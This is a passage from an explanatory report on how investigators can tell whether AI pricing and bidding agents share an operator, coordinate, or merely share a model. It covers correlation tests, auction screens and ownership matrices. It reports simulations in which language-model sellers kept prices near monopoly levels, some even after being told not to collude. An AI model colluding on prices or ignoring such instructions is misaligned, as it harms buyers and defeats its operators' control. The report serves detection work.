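The way Spiro measured errors may also explain much of the gap. Each model's error includes the same outcome, so the errors move together even when the forecasts don't. Suppose half the questions turn out "yes", and two forecasters independently pick every probability at random between 0 and 1. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the models reason alike, and it isn't comparable with a correlation calculated after removing the public facts.

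Still, different models may well agree when a market task resembles forecasting. If A and B both estimate what a used car will sell for, their agents could make similar bids even if they run on different models and have different owners. The investigator needs a baseline rate of agreement from the same market, since the rate from another task could be far too high or too low.

### Prices in markets with like and unlike models

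Separate operators whose agents run on the same model can end up charging high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a market with two sellers, where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.92. The agents could not communicate and were not told how demand worked. Most ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

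| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, both told to value future profit | $1.80 | 22% |
| Larger and smaller model (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |
| One values future profit, one only today's | $1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against a simpler learning program | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2 to 8% |

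Giving the sellers models of different sizes hardly changed the price, though they took more than twice as long to settle. Giving them different goals or different data lowered the price much more. Operators choose the goals and the data, so a shared model is only one of several things that two operators may have in common. If D and E copy their instructions from the same online guide and buy the same market data, they may keep prices high together without ever being in contact.

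The size of the effect depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. When the researchers told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less than the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high even when told not to collude.

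That paper questions whether firms still decide independently when they delegate their decisions to the same agent. It calls for regulators to certify such agents before firms may use them in markets, because the agents can cause the same harm as a cartel without leaving evidence of intent. Critics reply that results from small simulated markets may not carry over to real ones, and that the law already allows people to follow their rivals' prices. Whichever side is right, this isn't common control. The agents still have separate operators, since each firm keeps its own profit and can change its own agent's instructions.

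Keppo and colleagues compared two sizes of one model family, but Lee mixed models from different developers. In his market, four sellers set prices for 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. He used the cheapest current Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, gave all of them the same instructions, and ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times. His collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

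| The four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers have a negative index because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Price levels therefore don't show whether sellers share a model.

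Sellers can also set identical prices because they share a model, even if they have different operators. In Lee's data, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. If shops D and E opened on the same day at the same unusual price, an investigator might conclude that they shared an operator when two separate operators had asked the same model the same question. An investigator who knows the instructions could also use an opening price to help identify the model. Later prices are less useful for that, since sellers on different models often settled on the same price to the cent.

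In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A single operator controlling all the sellers could have earned far more by cutting every price to 2.05. Identical prices that are bad for the group are therefore better evidence of a shared habit than of a competent common operator.

### Using the model's other customers as a comparison

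The most practical way to tell a shared model from a shared operator is to compare the suspected agents with unconnected agents on the same model. Suppose A, B, D and E all run on Gemini, and the owners of D and E are known to be unconnected. If A and B are no more alike than D and E, the shared model is enough to explain the similarity. If A and B are much more alike, something else links them. That could be a shared operator, but it could also be a shared harness or a ready-made set of instructions, so the best comparison is with unconnected agents that also use the same harness and instructions.

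Changes over time can also help. When a developer updates its model, every agent on that model may behave differently from the same day, whoever runs it. When an operator rewrites its instructions, only its own agents change. Suppose A and B both start ending their prices in .97 one Thursday, while D and E, which use the same model, carry on as before. A model update wouldn't easily explain that. A shared model also wouldn't explain why A and B switched developers on the same night, though a shared software supplier could.

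### Harrington's test for a common pricing supplier

Suppliers of pricing software raise the same difficulty, because competitors may each have a good reason to buy the same product. In disputes like RealPage's, a court may need to know whether the customers decided to adopt the software together. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposes looking at how their prices change as more firms adopt:

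- If firms adopted independently, the average price of those using the software should not depend on how many use it.
- If they coordinated their adoption, that average should rise with the number of users.

The first prediction follows from how the supplier makes money. A shop will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. If the software were designed to charge high prices, every shop would gain from having expensive rivals, but a shop without the software would gain most because it could undercut them. Each shop would therefore pay less for the software. The supplier does better by keeping the average price at the competitive level and selling shops the ability to respond to demand, with higher prices when it is strong and lower prices when it is weak.

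This calculation changes if the shops agree that either all of them will adopt the software or none will, because no shop can then stay out and undercut the others. The supplier can then charge the most by designing the software to maximise its customers' joint profit, as the manager of a cartel would. As more shops join, fewer outsiders are left to undercut them, so the price that maximises the group's profit rises.

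Harrington's model shows how large the effect can be. Each of many shops sells a − bp + dP units, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals and a is the strength of demand, which varies around a mean of μ. Each unit costs c. If a share θ of the shops coordinate, the users' average price pᵤ and the other shops' price pₒ satisfy

pᵤ = [μ + (b − dθ)c + d(1 − θ)pₒ] / [2(b − dθ)]

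pₒ = [μ + bc + dθpᵤ] / [2b − d(1 − θ)].

With independent adoption, both averages stay at the competitive price, (μ + bc) / (2b − d). Suppose kitchen scales cost sellers €10 each (c = 10), with μ = 20, b = 1 and d = 0.5.

| Share of shops using the software | Users' average price if adoption was independent | Users' average price if adoption was coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | €20.00 | €20.00 |
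| Half | €20.00 | €21.71 |
| All | €20.00 | €25.00 |

At half adoption, shops outside a coordinated group would charge €20.24. This suggests also testing whether outsiders' prices rise with adoption and whether users charge more than outsiders. Harrington prefers to test whether users' prices rise with adoption, because outsiders may take time to respond, and users may charge less than outsiders, even under an agreement, if low-cost firms are the most likely to buy the software.

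The average has to cover periods of both strong and weak demand, because the software responds more sharply to demand when more shops use it, whether or not they coordinated. In the example, on a day when a is 24, independent users would charge about €22 if few shops had the software and €24 if all did. An analyst with data only from the busy weeks before Christmas would see prices rise with adoption and might wrongly infer an agreement.

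To run the test, an analyst needs to know which firms adopted the software (and preferably when), what prices they charged, and what else affected those prices, such as costs. The share of adopters must also vary, either over time or between towns. A competition authority can usually demand the software supplier's customer list and the prices, but a rival shop can't.

Even good data can mislead if early adopters differ from late ones. If firms with high prices buy the software first, the users' average price may fall as cheaper firms join, which would hide an agreement. The analyst needs differences in when firms adopt that are unrelated to their prices. These might arise if a supplier has too few staff to install its software everywhere at once.

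Harrington cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others as proof that the test is workable. Assad and others found that pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Three-station markets are more useful here, because coordinated adoption in a two-station market always means that both stations adopt, which leaves no variation to study.

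A positive result is circumstantial evidence and doesn't show which users joined the agreement. The test can also miss an agreement. If every firm in the market, including those without the software, has agreed to charge the monopoly price, prices will be high at every level of adoption.

The test is harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because their developers don't design them to set prices in one particular market. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.45 when one of the four sellers used Gemini, about 2.00 when two did, and 2.29 when all four did. Their average price rose with adoption although nobody had coordinated the sellers. The other sellers' models also changed between these markets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adoption, but it shows that agents that keep prices high on their own could produce a false alarm.

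Common control can have the same effect. An owner who buys the software for shops A, B and C makes one decision for all three and wants the software to maximise their joint profit. This is what Harrington means by coordinated adoption, but the owner has made no agreement with anyone. An analyst who counts the shops as three independent customers could mistake the owner's decision for a conspiracy, so the analyst has to group the shops by operator before starting the test.

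## Testing whether bids move together

Shops A and B sell the same kitchen scale, so their agents may also bid for the same advertising slot at the top of the search results. If one operator runs both agents, their bids may rise and fall together. But unconnected agents' bids may too, because every agent will offer more when more shoppers are searching. An investigator therefore has to remove the part of each bid that public information explains, then compare what remains.

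### From bids to residual correlation

Suppose the number of shoppers is the only public fact that affects bids. The investigator fits a line to each agent's bids, uses it to predict each bid from the number of shoppers, and subtracts the prediction from the actual bid. The remainder is the residual. Here are four rounds, with amounts in cents:

| Shoppers | A's bid | Prediction | Residual | B's bid | Prediction | Residual |
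|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 30 | +2 | 28 | 25 | +3 |
| 2,000 | 38 | 40 | −2 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 50 | −2 | 46 | 45 | +1 |
| 4,000 | 62 | 60 | +2 | 56 | 55 | +1 |

The bids themselves have a correlation of 0.98, mostly because both agents responded to the number of shoppers. To get the residual correlation, the investigator multiplies the two residuals in each round, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the two sums of squares:

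(6 + 10 − 2 + 2) / √(16 × 36) = 16/24 = 0.67.

Four rounds are far too few to prove anything, but the calculation is the same for four thousand.

The result depends on which public facts the investigator controls for. If a holiday makes every agent bid more and the investigator doesn't control for it, unconnected agents will have correlated residuals. In the experiment with twenty language models, controlling for more order features roughly halved the correlation between agents running on the same language model.

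Analysts often guard against missing facts by also subtracting the average bid in each round, which removes anything that affected all bidders equally. But one bidder can be above the average only if another is below it, so n independent, equally variable bidders will have a residual correlation of −1/(n − 1) instead of 0. With four bidders, the investigator should compare the correlation between A and B with −0.33.

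To judge whether chance could explain a correlation r over N shared rounds, the investigator can calculate Fisher's z:

z = √(N − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

If two agents' residuals are independent, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. This assumes that the rounds are independent of each other. If high bids come in streaks, the N rounds contain less information than N independent rounds would, and z will be too large.

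The investigator also has to allow for the number of pairs. Forty agents make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and with a threshold of 1.96, about 39 would look suspicious by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 780, which raises the threshold to about 4.0. The chance that even one pair of independent agents exceeds it is at most 5%.

| Shared rounds | z for a correlation of 0.25 | Smallest correlation that passes |
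|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 36.1 | 0.03 |

A and B fall just short of the test's threshold after 200 shared rounds but pass it easily after 1,000. An operator who keeps replacing its identities may never leave that many rounds to test.

Good leads lower the threshold because the investigator can test fewer pairs. If funding records had already linked ten pairs, for example, testing only those ten would lower the threshold to about 2.8, and A and B would pass after 200 rounds. The smaller correction is valid only if the investigator chooses the ten pairs before looking at their correlations.

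### Bajari and Ye's two conditions

Economists developed these tests to find cartels. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out what bids must look like when firms compete in a sealed-bid auction and each knows only its own cost. Later researchers have made most use of two of their conditions:

- Conditional independence: after an analyst allows for all public information about costs, one firm's bid doesn't help to predict another's.
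- Exchangeability: only costs affect how firms bid, not who the firms are. If two firms swapped costs, their patterns of bidding would swap too.

The residual correlation tests the first condition. To test exchangeability, an analyst needs something that changes firms' costs from one auction to the next, such as their distance from the job. The analyst can then estimate

bᵢₜ = β₀ + βᵢdᵢₜ + Σⱼ ηᵢⱼdⱼₜ + eᵢₜ,

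where bᵢₜ is firm i's bid in auction t, dᵢₜ is its distance from the job, the sum covers its rivals' distances and eᵢₜ is the residual. Under competition, βᵢ should be the same for every firm and ηᵢⱼ the same for every pair.

Suppose the owners of the six shops also bid for delivery jobs. A lowers its bid when E or F has a van near the job, but not when B does. If A and B have the same owner, A has no reason to undercut B, so ηᵢⱼ will differ between B and the others.

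Bajari and Ye describe an efficient cartel as one whose members compare costs before the auction. The member with the lowest cost bids seriously, while the rest stay out or submit high bids for show. One operator with several identities could do the same without persuading anyone. The two tests can therefore detect both cartels and common control, but they can't distinguish between them.

The researchers applied both tests to 495 contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Two pairs of firms failed at least one test. The largest firm in the market was in both pairs, and its owner had received a one-year prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s.

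Bajari and Ye then asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were plausible, and used the answers to compare competition with collusion by each pair. The estimated probability of competition was close to 1, because collusion would have implied much higher margins than the contractors thought realistic. They don't treat any of these results as proof, and a failed test is only a reason to investigate a pair further.

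Passing the tests does not prove innocence either. If every bidder in a market belongs to a cartel and each bids 1.1 times its competitive amount, the bids meet both conditions, but the buyer pays 10% more. An operator who controlled every agent in an auction could do this with one line of instructions. Bid data also help little when there is no observable variation in costs, because competition and a partial cartel can then produce the same bids.

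The tests missed many pairs of colluding firms in a well-documented cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, which rigged every tender from January 1999 to March 2005. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) reports that earlier work by Imhof questioned the tests for this reason.

In California, nearly every pair failed. Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, studied 724 highway contracts awarded between 2002 and 2008. They took the fourteen pairs of large bidders that had met in at least fifteen auctions and went through these steps:

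1. Divide each bid by the state engineers' estimate of the job's cost.
2. Predict this ratio from the bidder's distance, its capacity, how much of that capacity was in use, and the distance of its nearest competitor.
3. Remove anything that affected all bids on the same project.
4. Correlate the residuals of each pair, and test separately whether the paired firms responded to costs in the same way.

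Thirteen pairs failed the independence test and twelve failed the exchangeability test. Every pair failed at least one. The researchers had no outside evidence that any of these firms had colluded. This many failures could mean that collusion was widespread or that the model left out something about costs. The third step may also have contributed to the failures, because with just over four bidders per auction on average, even independent bidders could have shown a correlation of about −0.3.

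### Testing groups with known links

A test of pairs can miss a scheme in which each identity has a different task. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, studied such schemes in Italian auctions for roadworks. Each firm offered a discount on a maximum price, but the largest discount didn't necessarily win. The rules were meant to exclude bids that were too good to be true:

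1. Set aside the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of discounts, and average the rest.
2. Take the discounts that remain above this average, and average those.
3. Award the contract to the highest discount below the second average.

The researchers show that if each firm makes one bid, they should all offer no discount and let a lottery pick the winner. But suppose one firm secretly controls seven of the 50 bids. It offers a 1% discount through one identity and 2% through the other six, while the remaining 43 bids offer no discount. Setting aside the five highest and five lowest discounts leaves 38 bids at zero, one at 1% and one at 2%. The first average is 0.075% and the second is 1.5%, so the 1% bid wins. On a €300,000 contract, the firm is certain to receive €297,000. In the lottery, its seven bids would have had a 14% chance of winning, worth €42,000 on average.

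The six extra bids can't win, and they need not rise and fall with the winning one. Conley and Decarolis therefore measure how far a group's bids shift the winning threshold. They compare this shift with that of groups of firms matched on characteristics that affect costs. If very few of the comparison groups shift the threshold as much, coordination becomes a more likely explanation. A second test compares how often the group's members enter the same auctions. This test could also help detect commonly controlled agents, since an operator decides which of its identities take part.

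The researchers checked both tests on 276 auctions in Turin, where a court had found eight cartels made up of 95 firms. The court had confessions and recorded phone calls, so the researchers knew who had been working together. The tests found systematic evidence against seven of the cartels. Members of the eighth had rarely coordinated their bids and received lighter penalties.

Conley and Decarolis then applied the tests to 802 auctions elsewhere in northern Italy where nobody had established who colluded. About 4,000 firms had bid in the wider dataset, which makes eight million possible pairs and far more groups. They narrowed the search by starting with firms with known links, such as shared owners or managers, subcontracts, joint bids or nearby addresses. The groups that failed the tests affected at least 30% of the auctions. An investigator of AI agents could build candidate groups in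 the same way from funding records, shared servers and payment accounts.

The tests can't show whether a group is one firm with sham companies or a ring of separate firms. Even the Turin court couldn't convincingly identify the sham companies, because that required showing they wouldn't have existed without this type of auction. But it found that no cartel consisted only of a parent and its shams, since members had quarrelled over how to share the revenue.

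Another clue came when Italy moved some contracts to auctions in which the lowest price won. Extra bids were no longer useful, and 774 firms left the market, including 159 from groups that the tests had flagged. Many of the others were probably inefficient firms that couldn't compete on price.

Where no links are known, an investigator can search small groups for bids that are unusually close together. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) took every set of three firms that had bid together in at least three tenders and calculated measures such as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Bids of 90, 100 and 110 have a coefficient of 10%, while bids of 99, 100 and 101 have a coefficient of 1%. Programs trained on known cartels in Japan, Switzerland and Italy classified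 about 90% of the groups correctly.

Half of the groups in those tests were collusive, which is far more than an investigator should expect. If 10 groups in 1,000 were collusive and the program correctly classified 90% of both collusive and innocent groups, it would flag nine collusive groups and 99 innocent ones. The programs also need known cases to learn from, and a new market for AI agents may have none.

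Testing small groups of bids is useful because outsiders' bids can hide a cartel's pattern. In an earlier study, Wallimann, Imhof and Huber added three simulated competitive bids to each rigged tender in the Ticino data. When they screened all the bids in a tender together, they detected only 15% of the rigged tenders. When they also screened every subgroup of three or four bids, they classified 77 to 86% of tenders correctly, depending on how many competitive bids they had added.

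The Swiss competition authority opened an investigation in the See-Gaster region in 2013, based mainly on a statistical screen, and penalised eight firms in 2016. *Missing Bids* notes that prosecutors still need concrete evidence, but that screens can encourage cartel members to confess in return for leniency. This benefit largely disappears under common control, because there is no rival firm to confess.

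### Why one agent's bids are not enough

It would be simpler to examine each agent separately and flag any whose bids look uncompetitive. In a preprint, Xu and colleagues argue that some coordinated bidding would escape such a test however much data it used. They make three assumptions:

- Each agent's own bids follow exactly the same distribution as they would under competition.
- Coordination changes only how the unexplained parts of different agents' bids are related.
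- What the agents' bids have in common in one round is unrelated to what they have in common in the next.

Under these assumptions, A's record of bids has the same statistical properties whether or not A coordinates with B. A test that uses only A's record must therefore flag A equally often in both cases. If it wrongly flags 5% of competitive agents, it will also flag 5% of coordinating ones.

The two bidders described earlier, each equally likely to bid anything between 0 and 1, are an example. The seller receives 1/2 on average if their bids are identical and 2/3 if they are independent. The second figure follows from the chance that both independent bids are below x, which is x². The average winning bid is then

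∫₀¹ x × 2x dx = 2/3.

If one bidder instead bid high whenever the other bid low, so that their bids always added up to 1, the seller would receive 3/4. For bids like these, the seller therefore gains when the bidders take turns bidding high and loses when they bid identically.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the argument in simulations of up to 10,000 rounds. Six measures of a single bidder's record were little or no better than guessing at distinguishing coordinated markets from competitive ones. A pairwise test on the same data detected the coordination every time.

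Some researchers have proposed a different audit of single agents, which checks whether an agent could have earned more by consistently changing its bids. This also failed in the simulations. Competitive agents with some random variation in their bids missed at least as much profit as the coordinating agents, so an audit that passed the competitive agents would also pass the coordinating ones. This result holds in the simulated cases but hasn't been proved in general.

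The argument relies on strong assumptions. If the pattern that the bids share persists from round to round, each agent's own bids will contain streaks that a test of that agent alone can find. The first assumption also rules out many of the ways operators actually use extra identities. The supporting bids in Turin were extreme enough to stand out even without comparing firms. The argument shows that coordination can escape a single-agent test, but not how often this happens.

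Xu and colleagues also say that every empirical detection method they know of in research on algorithmic collusion examines one agent's prices or bids. This claim is too broad if it includes the methods that competition authorities already use against cartels. Bajari and Ye compare pairs of bidders, Imhof and Wallimann compare sets of three, and Conley and Decarolis test whole groups. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that correlating pairs of residuals is standard practice in cartel screening. Their criticism is fair for studies that test only whether pricing agents keep prices high, but investigators can still use the older tests.

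### When unlinked bidders also move together

A correlation can be much too strong to be chance and still be normal for its market. Xu and colleagues found this in 24 days of data from the Ethereum block auction, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. They measured the ambient dependence, which is the residual correlation between pairs of bidders not known to be linked, and looked for the level that only 5% of those pairs exceeded. A screen must use that level as its threshold to have a 5% false-positive rate.

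The level was 0.81 after the researchers removed pairs with a known common operator, and 0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time. In such a market, the correlation of 0.25 between A and B would be unremarkable, even though its z of 8.1 over 1,000 shared rounds practically rules out chance.

More data didn't solve the problem. The researchers repeated the calculation with fewer rounds for 55 pairs that had each shared at least 3,000. They also shuffled the bids to see how much correlation chance alone would produce.

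| Rounds used | Correlation that 5% of pairs exceeded | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The effect of chance almost vanished, but the correlation between bidders hardly changed. This may be because rival bidders see the same profitable transactions, whose value the public data don't fully capture. When the researchers removed five patterns common to many bidders, the correlation between bidders fell only to about 0.83, and the correlation that chance could produce doubled.

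The preprint says the values, which range from 0.50 to 0.81, are 20 to 32 times the threshold needed to rule out chance. That threshold assumes 20,000 shared rounds, but the data contain only 5,408. The values are still far above the threshold that the researchers obtained by shuffling the actual bids, at about 6 to 9 times as high.

It is less clear how much of the ambient dependence comes from bidders who are really independent. Over the 24 days, the operator labels covered only 9 of the 39 bidders, so some of the pairs treated as unlinked may share an operator. If so, 0.81 is too high. The 0.50 could be too low, because the timing filter assumes that bidders who submit at about the same time share infrastructure. If some of them are fast rivals, the filter removed pairs that belonged in the comparison.

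Some links can be detected even when ambient dependence is high. On the one day with better labels, the researchers tested whether residual correlation could identify 24 pairs known to share an operator. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair has a higher correlation than a randomly chosen pair without a known link. The AUC was 0.951 (95% interval 0.754 to 0.993), compared with 0.5 for guessing. The interval is wide because the 24 pairs came from only six operators.

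With a threshold of 0.80, the test flagged 23 of the 24 linked pairs (95.8%) and 5.4% of the others. Suppose 24 of the 780 pairs among 40 agents share an operator. At the same rates, the test would flag 23 of them and about 41 other pairs, so only about a third of the flagged pairs would be linked. The actual false-positive rate could be lower than 5.4%, because some of the pairs counted as errors may have an undiscovered link.

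Combining pairs into groups adds more errors. At a threshold of 0.90, the researchers' grouping method split one operator's five identities across groups and merged two operators labeled as separate.

The known pairs were also easy to detect. Half of them had a correlation above 0.9, and their operators had little reason to disguise it, because running several identities is lawful in this auction. An operator who wanted to hide the connection could add separate random variation to each agent's bids. The accuracy figures don't measure how many pairs disguised this way the test would find.

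The bidders in this auction don't run on language models either, so the ambient level and the accuracy may not apply to agents that do. An investigator needs a new comparison from the market under investigation, using pairs of agents known to have separate owners. Twenty such pairs would give only a rough threshold, because on average only one would lie in the top 5%.

Even a correlation far above the ambient level does not show whether A and B share an operator or have separate operators who coordinate. In the Ethereum auction, five same-operator pairs had correlations as high as 0.99 and seldom outbid each other, but two conspiring firms might behave the same way.

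## Testing whether agents serve a joint profit

Bids can move together without the bidders profiting from it. Xu and colleagues describe an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Two bidders each value the item at 1 and face an outsider who always bids 0.9. If the two pick random amounts between 0 and 1, their expected joint profit is 0.0093 when they choose independently, but only 0.0050 when they always choose the same amount.

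When the outsiders' bids also vary unpredictably, bidding alike can be profitable. In one of the researchers' simulations, five coordinating bidders faced four outsiders. The group's share of wins fell from 56% to 46%, but its joint profit rose because it paid less for what it won. So neither co-movement nor market share shows whether shops A and B serve a joint profit. An investigator has to find out whether one agent gives up profit for the other's sake. A competing shop has no lasting reason to do this, but a firm that runs both shops will have one do it whenever the other gains more than the first loses.

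### The ownership matrix

Economists who study mergers use an ownership matrix to record whose profit each price takes into account. The matrix has a row and a column for every shop. The entry in row A and column B is the weight that whoever sets A's price gives to B's profit. A weight of 0 means that B's profit doesn't count, and 1 means that it counts as much as A's own. A weight in between may suit an operator with a partial stake. If A and B share an operator and D is independent, the matrix is:

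| | A's profit | B's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's price | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D's price | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all three shops competed, only the diagonal would contain ones. Each matrix predicts different prices, because the best price for shop i satisfies

qᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (pⱼ − cⱼ) ∂qⱼ/∂pᵢ = 0,

where H is the matrix, q is sales, p is price, c is cost per unit and ∂qⱼ/∂pᵢ is the change in shop j's sales when shop i's price rises slightly. The first term is what shop i gains by charging its remaining customers more. The sum subtracts the profit on customers who leave and adds back the profit on those who go to a shop whose profit counts.

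Suppose A and B are the only two sellers of a kitchen scale that costs each of them €20. Their sales are

q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + p₂ and q₂ = 100 − 2p₂ + p₁.

If A and B compete, A maximizes its own profit when 100 − 2p₁ + p₂ − 2(p₁ − 20) = 0. B's condition is the same with the prices swapped, so both charge 140/3 ≈ €46.67. If one firm runs both, the left side of A's condition gains the term (p₂ − 20), which is B's profit on each customer who moves from A to B. B's condition changes in the same way, and both prices rise to €60.

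An investigator who sees that each shop sells 40 scales at €60 can calculate the cost that each matrix implies. The competitive matrix fits only if a scale costs the shop €40, and the joint matrix fits only if it costs €20, so a supplier's invoice could show which matrix applies.

Without an invoice, the investigator can use an event that changes demand but not costs. Suppose a television baking contest adds 10 to each shop's sales at any given prices, and both shops raise their price to €65. The joint matrix still implies a cost of €20. The competitive matrix implies that the cost rose from €40 to €42.50 just as the contest aired, which is hard to believe. To test rival matrices, economists estimate demand, calculate the costs that each matrix implies, and reject a matrix if its implied costs change when real costs should not have.

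The method needs sales figures as well as prices, so a marketplace can use it more easily than a rival shop can. It also assumes that the agents choose the most profitable prices. Language models don't always do this, and when they don't, every matrix may fit badly.

### A cost rise at one shop

A change in one shop's costs gives a more direct test. Suppose A's supplier raises its price by €6 and B's doesn't. If the shops compete, their conditions become

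4p₁ = 100 + 2c₁ + p₂ and 4p₂ = 100 + 2c₂ + p₁.

Let x be the change in A's price and y the change in B's. Then 4x = 12 + y and 4y = x, which gives y = 12/15 = 0.80 and x = 3.20. B raises its price by €0.80 because A has become a weaker competitor.

If one firm runs both shops, the conditions are

4p₁ = 100 + 2c₁ − c₂ + 2p₂ and 4p₂ = 100 + 2c₂ − c₁ + 2p₁.

Now 4x = 12 + 2y and 4y = 2x − 6. The first equation gives x = 3 + y/2. Putting that into the second gives 4y = y, so y = 0 and x = 3. A charges €63 and B stays at €60.

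B's price doesn't change because two effects cancel out. A's higher price sends B more customers, which is a reason for B to charge more. But A's profit on each scale has fallen from €40 to €37, so the firm now earns less from a customer who leaves B for A. This is an equally strong reason for B to charge less to keep the extra customers.

The exact zero depends on demand being linear and on each shop's price having the same effect on the other's sales. Suppose instead that a €1 rise at B still sends one customer to A, but a €1 rise at A sends only half a customer to B on average. A jointly run B would then cut its price by €0.44, while a competing B would raise it by €0.39. If the two effects were swapped, a jointly run B would raise its price by €0.44 and a competing B by €0.77. Curved demand also changes B's response. In the logit model, where each shopper picks one product or buys nothing,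 a jointly run B lowers its price. An investigator therefore has to estimate demand before deciding which response to expect.

B's price may also stay the same because an independent owner has told the agent to charge three times what a scale costs, whatever A charges. The investigator can check this by looking at how B responds when A changes its price for other reasons. The two predictions also differ by less than 2% of B's price, so the test needs many cost changes or very steady prices.

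### What a cartel member won't accept

A perfect cartel passes the same test. If separate owners of A and B agree to maximise their total profit, they use the same matrix of ones and choose the same €63 and €60. The test can show that the prices serve a joint profit, but not whether one firm or two control the agents.

The difference may appear in how the profit is divided, because a separate owner joins a cartel only if the owner gains. The table shows each shop's profit at three levels of A's cost, with B's cost fixed at €20.

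| A's cost | A's profit, competing | A's profit, joint prices | B's profit, competing | B's profit, joint prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €1,422 | €1,600 | €1,422 | €1,600 |
| €26 | €1,139 | €1,258 | €1,509 | €1,720 |
| €50 | €321 | €250 | €1,881 | €2,200 |

At a cost of €50, the prices that maximise total profit leave A with €71 less than it would earn by competing. An operator that controlled both agents would accept that because B gains €319. A separate owner of A would refuse unless B paid it at least €71 or the two agreed on prices that suited A better. If A keeps giving up profit to B's benefit and A's owner receives no payment, common control becomes the more likely explanation.

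A cartel also has to deal with cheating. Suppose both costs are €20 and both shops charge €60. If A secretly cuts its price to €50, it earns €1,800 that period instead of €1,600. If B responds by competing in every later period, A earns €1,422 in each of them. Staying in the cartel is worthwhile only if A's owner values a euro in the next period at 53 cents or more today. A single operator of both shops has no reason to make the same cut, because B would lose €400 while A gained €200. It therefore needs no threat to keep prices up.

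Price wars that start when one shop undercuts the other are therefore evidence of separate interests. The absence of price wars is much weaker evidence of shared interests, because a cartel with a credible threat may never have to carry it out. The contrast can also fail when one company owns both shops, because A and B may still fight over customers if each manager's bonus is based on their own shop's profit.

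### Why learning agents blur the difference

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try different prices to see what they earn. A low trial price can look like cheating on a price agreement, and the other agent's adjustment can look like punishment, even though the owners have no agreement. Two agents run by one operator may also behave like rivals if the operator rewards each for its own shop's profit.

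Losses are also weak evidence, because an independent agent can miss out on profit by pricing badly, as some of Lee's Gemini sellers did. A loss points to common control only if another identity profits from it.

It also matters whether an owner had time to notice that an agent was pricing badly. An independent owner might leave such an agent running over a weekend, but few would pay its bills for six months without changing its instructions. The distinction between a cartel and common control probably still holds for learning agents, but it applies to their owners' decisions over weeks or months rather than to each move an agent makes.

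With AI agents, the ownership matrix may exist in writing, because an operator has to specify what each agent should maximise. An instruction such as "raise the combined profit of both shops" is equivalent to a row of ones in the matrix, which gives both shops' profits equal weight. An authority that can demand the instructions should read them before estimating anything. If it finds no such instruction, it still has to check who chose the agents' fixed rules, because a price floor that suits both shops can have the same effect.

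### Identities that seldom outbid each other

In an auction, an investigator can check how often one identity takes the lead from another. Xu and colleagues found five pairs of identities in the Ethereum block auction, each pair run by a single operator. Bids within a pair had correlations of up to 0.992, but the two identities overtook each other at rates of only 0.028 to 0.060.

The auction's winner pays its own bid, so an operator would avoid outbidding its other identity because it would pay more for a block it was already winning. A rival has no such reason to hold back. But two rivals may also rarely outbid each other if one is much stronger or if they want different blocks. An investigator should therefore compare a suspicious pair with separately owned pairs of similar strength.

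According to Xu and colleagues, a screen for conspiracy would flag these five lawful pairs first. They know of no behavioural statistic that distinguishes conspiring firms from a single operator.

The researchers argue that conspirators face a dilemma when the screen also looks at the timing of bids. If the conspirators bid at different times, the screen can use a lower correlation threshold, which the researchers calculate would cut what a group of five could take from 10.6% of the seller's revenue to 4.6%. If the five bid at the same time to avoid the lower threshold, they look like one operator with five identities.

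### Bidders who raise prices and rarely win

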